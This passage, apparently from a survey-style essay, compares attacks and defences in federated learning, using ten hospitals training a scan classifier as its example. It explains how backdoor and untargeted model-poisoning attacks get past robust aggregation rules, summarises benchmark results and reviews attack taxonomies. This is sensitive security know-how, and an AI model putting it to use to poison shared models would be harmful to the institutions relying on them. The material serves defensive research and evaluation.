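Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. According to *SoK*, their attack uses edge cases, inputs unlikely to appear in ordinary training or test data. For example, the attacker can mix old Swedish handwritten digits into a collection of modern ones. The attacker also keeps each update small enough that norm clipping doesn't shrink it.

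The reply addresses the fact that honest clients in the 2019 experiments held correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker was targeting, so they could correct the model. With edge cases, honest clients have few or no such examples. The two papers are compatible, because norm clipping can work well against enlarged updates and poorly against small ones that honest clients do not correct.

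The tests by Dao and colleagues support this explanation. When malicious clients enlarged their updates in a single round, norm clipping reduced the attack success rate on photographs from 99.4 per cent to zero. Clipping made almost no difference against edge cases planted in handwriting over many rounds, where the success rate was 93.8 per cent with clipping and 91.6 per cent with plain averaging.

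Also in 2020, Fang, Cao and colleagues showed in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that robust rules could fail at the task they were designed for. They adapted an untargeted attack to each rule. Roughly, the attacker estimates which way each parameter would normally move and pushes it the other way, as far as the rule allows. According to *FedGuard*, the attack gets past Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean.

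This is possible because most robust rules only limit how far the result can be from the honest average. *SoK* explains that such a limit does not ensure that the result points in the right direction. Suppose the honest updates to a single parameter have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1. With $\kappa = 1/8$, the result can be 0.35 away from the mean, so it could be −0.25 and move the parameter the wrong way. The theorem about Krum guarantees the right direction on average, but only while the noise in honest updates is small compared with the true gradient.

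### Testing the same defences against both kinds of attack

For years, researchers mostly tested defences against either untargeted attacks or backdoors. *SoK*, published in 2025, tests each of 17 defences against eight untargeted attacks and seven targeted ones, of which six are backdoors and one is a form of label flipping. It uses two datasets (handwritten digits and small photographs), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among clients, which makes 2,040 combinations.

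The table shows averages for some of the defences. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1 per cent on digits and 71.2 per cent on photographs.

| Server's rule | Digits: accuracy under untargeted attacks (%) | Photographs: accuracy under untargeted attacks (%) | Digits: success of targeted attacks (%) | Photographs: success of targeted attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
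| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

A defence's accuracy under untargeted attacks is a poor guide to how well it stops targeted ones. FLTrust had the highest accuracy on photographs, but targeted attacks against it still succeeded nearly half the time. Krum had one of the lowest accuracies on photographs but the lowest attack success rate in the table.

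Krum's theorem concerns convergence, yet in tests on digits Krum did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks and was among the better defences against backdoors. It discards every update but one, and if the backdoored updates stand out at all, the one it keeps will usually be honest. So a hospital should use test results to judge whether a defence works against backdoors, rather than assume it fails because its proof doesn't cover them.

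*SoK* also varied the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50 in tests on handwritten digits. Under untargeted attacks, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35 per cent, while FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1 per cent. Krum's theorem does not cover the largest of these attacks, because it requires $2f + 2 < n$, and with 24 malicious clients out of 50, $2f + 2$ is exactly 50. Against backdoors, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated the most as the number of malicious clients grew, and FLAME did best.

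### Why the benchmarks disagree

Dao and colleagues found FLAME far less effective. With a fixed pattern on photographs, the attack success rate was 84.2 per cent under FLAME and 58.2 per cent under plain averaging. FLAME caught only 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates, and 95.9 per cent of the updates it removed were honest.

In *SoK*, every client took part in every round, whereas Dao and colleagues picked ten of their 100 clients at random each round, so some rounds had no malicious client and others had several. They also started the attack after the model had converged and gave each malicious client different data. Any of these differences could have made the malicious updates harder to recognise, and neither paper isolates the cause. A group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round is closer to the set-up in *SoK*.

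The averages in *SoK* can also hide a successful attack, and an attacker needs only one that works. If one of the seven targeted attacks succeeded every time and the other six each succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time, the average would be 17.9 per cent, the same as FLAME's on photographs.

Averaging over rounds can also hide a successful attack. Robust learning rate, a defence that reverses the direction of some parameter changes, held the fixed-pattern backdoor on photographs to an average success rate of 11.3 per cent over the last thirty rounds of the attack. But at its peak the backdoor worked 100 per cent of the time, so a hospital that started using the model then would have got a model with a fully working backdoor.

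Tests of IBA, the strongest computed trigger, show why planted behaviour is hard to measure. Dao and colleagues tested it against multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores. They told the server exactly how many malicious updates to expect in each round. The server removed 81.8 per cent of the malicious updates, but the trigger still worked 100 per cent of the time. Computed triggers can fool even an honestly trained model much of the time, so part of this success may come from a weakness the model already had, which a defence that only inspects updates cannot remove.

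### Which defences cover both, and what they assume

None of these defences reliably stops both kinds of attack in every test. The ones that come closest make different assumptions.

FLAME groups updates that point in similar directions, discards the outliers, shrinks long updates to the median length and adds noise. It needs an honest majority but no data on the server. In *SoK*, its performance depended heavily on whether clients had similar data. On a digit-recognition task where each client sent one gradient per round, accuracy under untargeted attacks was 94.4 per cent with similar data and 55.0 per cent with dissimilar data. Hospitals with different patients would be closer to the second case.

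FLTrust needs a small, clean dataset on the server. In each round, the server computes its own update from these data and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. It can therefore work without an honest majority. In the same test on digits, FLTrust reached 95.4 per cent with similar data and 88.3 per cent with different data, a much smaller drop than FLAME's.

But FLTrust also depends on how good the server's data are. *FedGuard* tested it with 90 per cent of clients malicious and a clean dataset of about seven digit images, one ten-thousandth the size of the full collection. FLTrust's accuracy was 26.16 per cent. Seven images cannot include all ten digits, so this result is weak evidence of how FLTrust would do with a few hundred.

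Dao and colleagues consider it unrealistic for the server to hold clean data, because federated learning is meant to keep data with the clients. This objection is strong for private phone messages but weaker for hospitals, which could agree on a small set of public or specially approved scans. But the set would have to resemble the hospitals' own scans, or the server might treat honest updates as suspect.

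*FedGuard*'s own defence instead requires every client to train on the server's clean images along with its private data. Before training starts, the server simulates honest clients and several known attacks, and trains a detector to distinguish honest models from malicious ones by their confidence on those images. In the test with eight clients, the detector excluded all seven malicious clients, including the one with the backdoor, in every round, and accuracy was 84.82 per cent.

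This is evidence that the defense works against the backdoor tested, because a client that the server always excludes cannot influence the model. But the paper reports accuracy and the number of malicious clients admitted, not the attack success rate. The detector also learned from simulated examples of known attacks. A malicious client that trained normally on the shared images and used a different kind of backdoor might be harder to detect.

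Ben Ghali and colleagues designed FL-CLEANER for both Byzantine and backdoor attacks and describe the results separately, which makes their claim clearer than most. They say it blocks all the Byzantine attacks they tested and "mitigates the effects" of backdoors, while rejecting fewer than 1 per cent of honest clients. The server feeds a few chosen inputs to each client's model and rejects clients whose models process them unusually. The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that the server has some test data. The researchers tested it only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, so its performance on medical scans is unknown.

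The 2026 paper *Resilient Federated Chain* also tests its defence against both kinds of attack, using label flipping as the "byzantine attack" and one backdoor, and concludes that the defence withstands both. One attack of each kind is limited evidence, because many defences in the larger benchmarks stop one backdoor but fail against another.

Most of these methods require the server to see each client's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this, so hospitals that use it to protect patients may have to give up these defences or find a cryptographic way to combine the two. The extra computation can also be a problem. *SoK* measured DnC, which looks for outliers along the direction in which updates vary most, as needing 735 times as much computation as plain averaging. Krum, the median and similar rules needed between 15 and 53 times as much as plain averaging.

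### Faults in how researchers test defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed fifty papers on defences and found six common faults that can give a false impression of how strong a defence is.

| Fault | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Using a dataset on which attacks do little damage | About 30% relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% |
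| Using a training algorithm that converges slowly | About 40% |
| Ignoring large systems such as networks of phones | Only 24% tested them |
| Testing only simple attacks | About 40% |
| Reporting only overall accuracy | Only 4% evaluated clients separately |

Attacks may do little damage on an easy dataset or in a very large system, whether or not the defence works. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, 50 of whom took part in each round. The attack had no effect even on plain averaging, so a new defence tested only in this setting would have appeared to work perfectly.

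A slow training algorithm can make a defence look weaker than it is, because it gives attackers more rounds to do damage. And if researchers test a new defence with a faster algorithm than they use for competing defences, some of the new defence's apparent advantage may come from the algorithm.

Overall accuracy can hide harm to honest clients, just as it can hide backdoors. If a robust rule keeps discarding updates from a children's hospital, the classifier may work badly there while its average accuracy over all ten hospitals stays high. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each label. This would also help reveal a targeted attack on one label, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the test scans included its trigger.

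The six faults do not include failing to test backdoors. Khan and colleagues test only untargeted attacks, which they consider stronger, and call backdoors "much weaker" because backdoors affect only some inputs. That is reasonable if strength means lost accuracy, but a hospital might well prefer a classifier that is obviously broken to one that misses certain tumours without anyone noticing.

Researchers also disagree about which untargeted attacks make a good test. Khan and colleagues call random noise and sign flipping naive, and say that earlier work found them ineffective. But in *SoK*, these were among the most damaging attacks on average. On photographs, random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent under the much more elaborate attack by Fang and colleagues. The calculated attack from *A Little Is Enough* left it at 70.1 per cent, compared with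 71.2 per cent without an attack.

Both views can be right, since *SoK* averages over many defences. Some of these defences look for suspicious patterns but have no protection against very large changes, so simple noise can defeat them. Rules such as the median handle noise well and need to be tested with subtler attacks. It is safest to test a defence against both simple attacks and attacks designed for it, because it may fail against either.

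The same advice applies to backdoors. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the attackers don't know which aggregation rule the server uses, so an attacker who did know might do better than the reported figures suggest. Ben Ghali and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings.

Faulty tests can also make attacks look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL, an attack that computes its trigger, allowed pixel values that a real image could not have. The attack became much less effective once they corrected this. Tests of another attack, Neurotoxin, measured the backdoor's success on the same data used to plant it. A defence that failed in either of these tests might therefore do better against an attacker who is limited to valid pixel values or whose backdoor has to work on new images.

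## Ways to describe an attack without ambiguity

Researchers have classified attacks in several ways that could replace or clarify the word "Byzantine". A good classification would give every attack exactly one label, specify in that label what a defence has to prevent, and include some way to describe accidental faults.

### NIST's four kinds of poisoning

The closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wanted to give AI researchers and security staff a common set of terms. They use "poisoning" for any attack during training, and discuss it under four headings:

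- **Availability poisoning** is another name for an untargeted attack.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs.
- **Backdoor poisoning** relies on a trigger. The glossary's example is a square of white pixels, as in case 3.
- **Model poisoning** changes the model directly, in federated learning through malicious updates.

The glossary has no entry for "Byzantine". The chapter on poisoning mentions "Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules" as a defence against model poisoning, but does not call any attack Byzantine.

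Vassilev and colleagues say they classify these attacks "according to their adversarial objective", but one of their categories, model poisoning, is a method. They acknowledge that attackers use it both to ruin models and to plant backdoors. Model poisoning therefore includes both case 1, which is also availability poisoning, and case 4, which is also backdoor poisoning.

The report's index also gives each type of attack a code. Model poisoning has three: NISTAML.011 for harming availability, NISTAML.026 for harming integrity, and NISTAML.051 for attacks by a supplier. These codes show the goal, which the heading leaves out. But for models that classify or predict, the index lists "data poisoning" only under availability, although the attacker in case 3 poisons data to plant a backdoor. The codes may change, because the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has noted since June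 2025 that there is an error on the page where the index begins.

The mixed headings are useful in practice because each has its own defences. Monitoring ordinary accuracy usually reveals availability poisoning, while some backdoor defences involve trying to reconstruct the trigger. The headings may be convenient for a hospital looking for a defence, but someone using them to count attacks could count case 4 twice.

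The classification behind the headings is clearer, because it records the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge separately. In those terms, case 3 harms integrity and requires control of some training data. It also requires control of some test data, because somebody has to add the white square to a scan later. Case 5 fits neither version, because the report defines harm to availability and integrity as "deliberate interference" and excludes failures that occur without an attacker.

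### A checklist of capabilities

Avent and colleagues list five characteristics of an attacker's capabilities, separately from the attacker's goal. The table shows how they apply to case 3 if the attacker can change the hospital's stored images but not its software.

| Characteristic | Options | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Poisoning data, poisoning updates, or altering inputs when the model is in use (evasion) | Poisoning data, then evasion when somebody adds the square to a new scan |
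| Model inspection | Seeing no parameters, an old version or the current ones | None, unless the attacker can also read the model on the hospital's computer |
| Collusion | None, within one round or across rounds | None |
| Participation rate | One round or continuous | Continuous, because every hospital takes part in every round |
| Adaptability | Fixed in advance or changing during training | Fixed, because the attacker adds the images once |

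The table works better as a checklist than as a source of names, because choosing one option from each row gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 108$ combinations. The distinctions in its rows matter to defences. For example, arbitrary updates can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can, partly because the attacker can react during training.

Avent and colleagues say their list is "not a full list". It leaves out how many clients the attacker controls, whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule, and whether the attacker can see honest clients' updates. Krum's guarantee depends on the number of malicious clients, so a description of an attack is incomplete without that number.

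### What the attacker changes and what suffers

The scheme from Xie and colleagues is more compact, with labels such as "data-to-model" and "composite". But each label combines a method with a goal, and an attack can match only one of the two, as case 3 does.

One way to remove the ambiguity would be to use "data-to-model" only for the method and state the goal separately. This would give the same four combinations as sorting attacks by goal and method, so the new names would add little.

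Xie and colleagues also divide model-to-model attacks, which tamper with updates, by whether they require information about honest clients. Sending random noise does not, but sending a large negative multiple of the sum of the honest gradients does. A defence that hides honest updates from other clients could hinder the second attack but not the first.

The scheme has no label for accidents, because all its definitions involve someone tampering with or intercepting something. One of the listed attacks flips four bits in some of the numbers in an update, but a memory fault could also flip bits.

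### Fake and compromised clients

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) classifies attacks by where the malicious clients come from. It found that some researchers assume an attacker takes over a few real clients, usually less than 1 per cent, while others assume an attacker adds many fake ones, usually more than 10 per cent. Fake clients are easy to create because one computer can imitate many phones, but they have no real data.

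The paper also proposes a hybrid attack. The attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to simulate honest updates. The attacker then uses these simulated updates to calculate a harmful update that can get past the server's rule. Every malicious client, real or fake, sends this harmful update.

Mozaffari and colleagues tested this on photographs with ten labels, divided among 1,000 real clients. The server used the median, and the table shows the results when a fifth of all clients were malicious. The costs assume that a hacked device sells for \$1 and that one in a hundred such devices has the right application and data.

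| Malicious clients | Cost | Highest accuracy during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | \$251 | 32.8 |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | \$250 | 13.3 |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | \$500 | 11.5 |
| 200 compromised | \$20,000 | 10.6 |

Random guessing among the ten labels would be about 10 per cent accurate. One compromised client made the fake clients almost as damaging as 200 compromised clients, even though it had no images for three of the labels. Describing an attack only as "20 per cent malicious clients" therefore leaves out large differences in the effort it takes and the damage it does.

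The distinction does not cover the attacker's goal, and every attack in the paper is untargeted. It also does not separate the first four cases from one another, because they all involve a compromised hospital. Ten hospitals that know one another would probably notice if a fake eleventh hospital joined.

Treating fake clients as a separate kind of attack can also create overlaps. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) describes its terms as "mutually exclusive", but the 251 fake clients fit both categories of participant attack that it highlights. These are Byzantine attacks, in which participants send arbitrary updates that harm the model's performance, and Sybil attacks, in which attackers cooperate or invent extra clients.

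### How the schemes compare

The last row shows the four combinations of goal and method for comparison.

| Scheme | Exactly one label for each attack? | States what to prevent? | Covers accidental faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four headings | No, cases 1 and 4 each fit two | Yes, except for model poisoning | No |
| Capability checklist | No, it gives a profile instead | Only if the author adds the goal | No, but the same survey discusses faults separately |
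| Data-to-model scheme | No, case 3 fits none | Partly, because "composite" is vague | No |
| Fake or compromised | No, hybrid attacks use both | No | No |
| Goal and method | Usually, apart from borderline attacks | Yes | No |

Sorting by goal and method does best on the first two tests. No scheme has a label for a fault, because the schemes were designed to classify attacks, but a server has to cope with both attacks and faults.

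### Case 3: the white square

Authors disagree about whether case 3 is Byzantine, but "backdoor planted by data poisoning" is a good short name for it. From this name, the hospital can tell that it should test the model on scans with triggers and not rely on proof that each client ran the training program correctly.

A threat model should state the most that the attacker can do, not just what the attacker did. An attacker who controls the hospital's whole computer but chose only to change the images could switch to case 4 in the next round. A defence designed only for poisoned data might then fail.

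Overstating the attacker's power can also lead to a less effective defense. Avent and colleagues suggest that the Byzantine threat model may be too strong for data poisoning, and that a rule designed for this weaker attacker might work better. A later proof supports them by showing that plain averaging can beat robust rules when attackers change only labels.

### Case 5: the memory fault

In case 5, one hospital accidentally sends scrambled numbers. Avent and colleagues discuss three kinds of accidental failure: clients that do not report back, errors in preparing data, and distorted updates, the last of which covers case 5. They consider accidents generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

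They also call distorted updates and noisy data "mild forms" of poisoning, but a memory fault can distort an update severely. Computers often store a parameter as a 32-bit number, and some of those bits set its scale. If the update for one parameter is 0.01 and a fault flips the highest scale bit, the value becomes about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$. Averaging over ten hospitals would still leave about $3.4 \times 10^{35}$ and ruin the model, whereas the median would be almost unaffected.

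In case 5, describing what must remain true of the model is more useful than describing what the client wanted, because the description applies whether or not there is an attacker. The model must stay accurate even if one hospital's update contains arbitrary numbers. "Arbitrary fault at one client" is an adequate name. Shejwalkar and colleagues use "Byzantine failures" for such faults and contrast them with deliberate untargeted attacks.

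### A threat model in one sentence

These cases suggest a sentence that any paper on defences could fill in:

*Up to f of n clients, which may be faulty, compromised or fake, can change their data or send any update in certain rounds, with certain knowledge, and the defence must keep certain measures within certain limits.*

For the ten hospitals, it might read:

*One of the ten hospitals, whether faulty or under an attacker's control, may send any update in any round, knowing the shared model and the aggregation rule but not the other hospitals' updates, and the defence must keep accuracy within two percentage points of normal and the success rate of a white-square trigger below 5 per cent.*

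This covers all five cases, because "any update" includes updates from honest training on false data. The limits are only examples, but they make the claim testable.

Adding "Byzantine" before "hospitals" would not change what the sentence requires, so the word is harmless here, and leaving it out loses nothing.

A description of an attack should state how many clients the attacker controls, because that number can make the threat realistic or absurd. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that leading attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25 per cent of clients. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, that would be up to 250 million phones.

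Two papers show that an attack can be described clearly with or without the word "Byzantine". Khan and colleagues do not use it. They state that the attacker wants to lower accuracy on all inputs, knows the aggregation rule, usually sees every client's gradients, and controls 20 per cent of clients unless otherwise stated. Xiang and colleagues (2023) use "Byzantine" for clients that may be fake or compromised, but they also specify that the attacker wants to make the model unusable, sees everything honest clients hold and send, and can adapt the attack to the defence. A reader of either paper can tell that its results do not cover backdoors.

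### Three policies for the word

Authors could keep the broad meaning and always add the goal, as in "untargeted Byzantine attack" or "Byzantine backdoor attack". The broad meaning fits the 1982 Byzantine generals problem and the 2017 theorem about Krum, and it also covers accidental faults. Older papers that used the word broadly would need no reinterpretation. However, authors may not always include the goal, since they tend to shorten long terms, as the *Blades* paper did. Readers who know only the narrow meaning may also find "Byzantine backdoor attack" contradictory.

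Reserving "Byzantine" for untargeted attacks would be redundant, because "untargeted" already describes them. Readers could also mistake older theorems about arbitrary updates for theorems about one kind of attacker. In *A Little Is Enough*, "Byzantine" clients also plant backdoors, so anyone citing it would have to explain the mismatch. The narrower usage would, however, match several recent surveys and let authors contrast "Byzantine" with "backdoor".

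The remaining option is to stop calling attacks Byzantine and keep the word for the theory of arbitrary faults, including theorems in which clients may send anything. Vassilev and colleagues come close to this, as do Mozaffari and colleagues, who write of "poisoning" by "malicious clients" but of "Byzantine-robust" aggregation rules. Authors would then have to describe an attack by its goal and method.

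This policy is awkward because a client that plants a backdoor would still be Byzantine in a theorem, but its attack would not be Byzantine in the experiments. The phrase "Byzantine-robust" would also remain in use, and it would still be unclear what the aggregation rule protects. Mozaffari and colleagues even list plain averaging, which they call non-robust, as one of three categories of "Byzantine-robust aggregation rules".

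Avoiding the word "Byzantine" for attacks still seems the best choice in experimental papers, because it removes the ambiguity where it does the most harm. In a paper that proves a theorem, the broad meaning works well as long as the paper states what it guarantees. The narrow meaning is the hardest to justify, since it saves no words and changes the meaning of earlier results.

These policies can't change existing papers, so someone searching for untargeted attacks will still have to try "Byzantine", "untargeted", "availability" and "denial of service", and then check how each paper uses the term. If new papers drop the word "Byzantine", searches for it will miss them unless their authors list it as a keyword.

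An author citing an older paper can keep its title and terms but needs to add what its attackers could do and what the researchers measured. For the Krum paper, "clients may send any vector, and the guarantee concerns convergence" would be enough.
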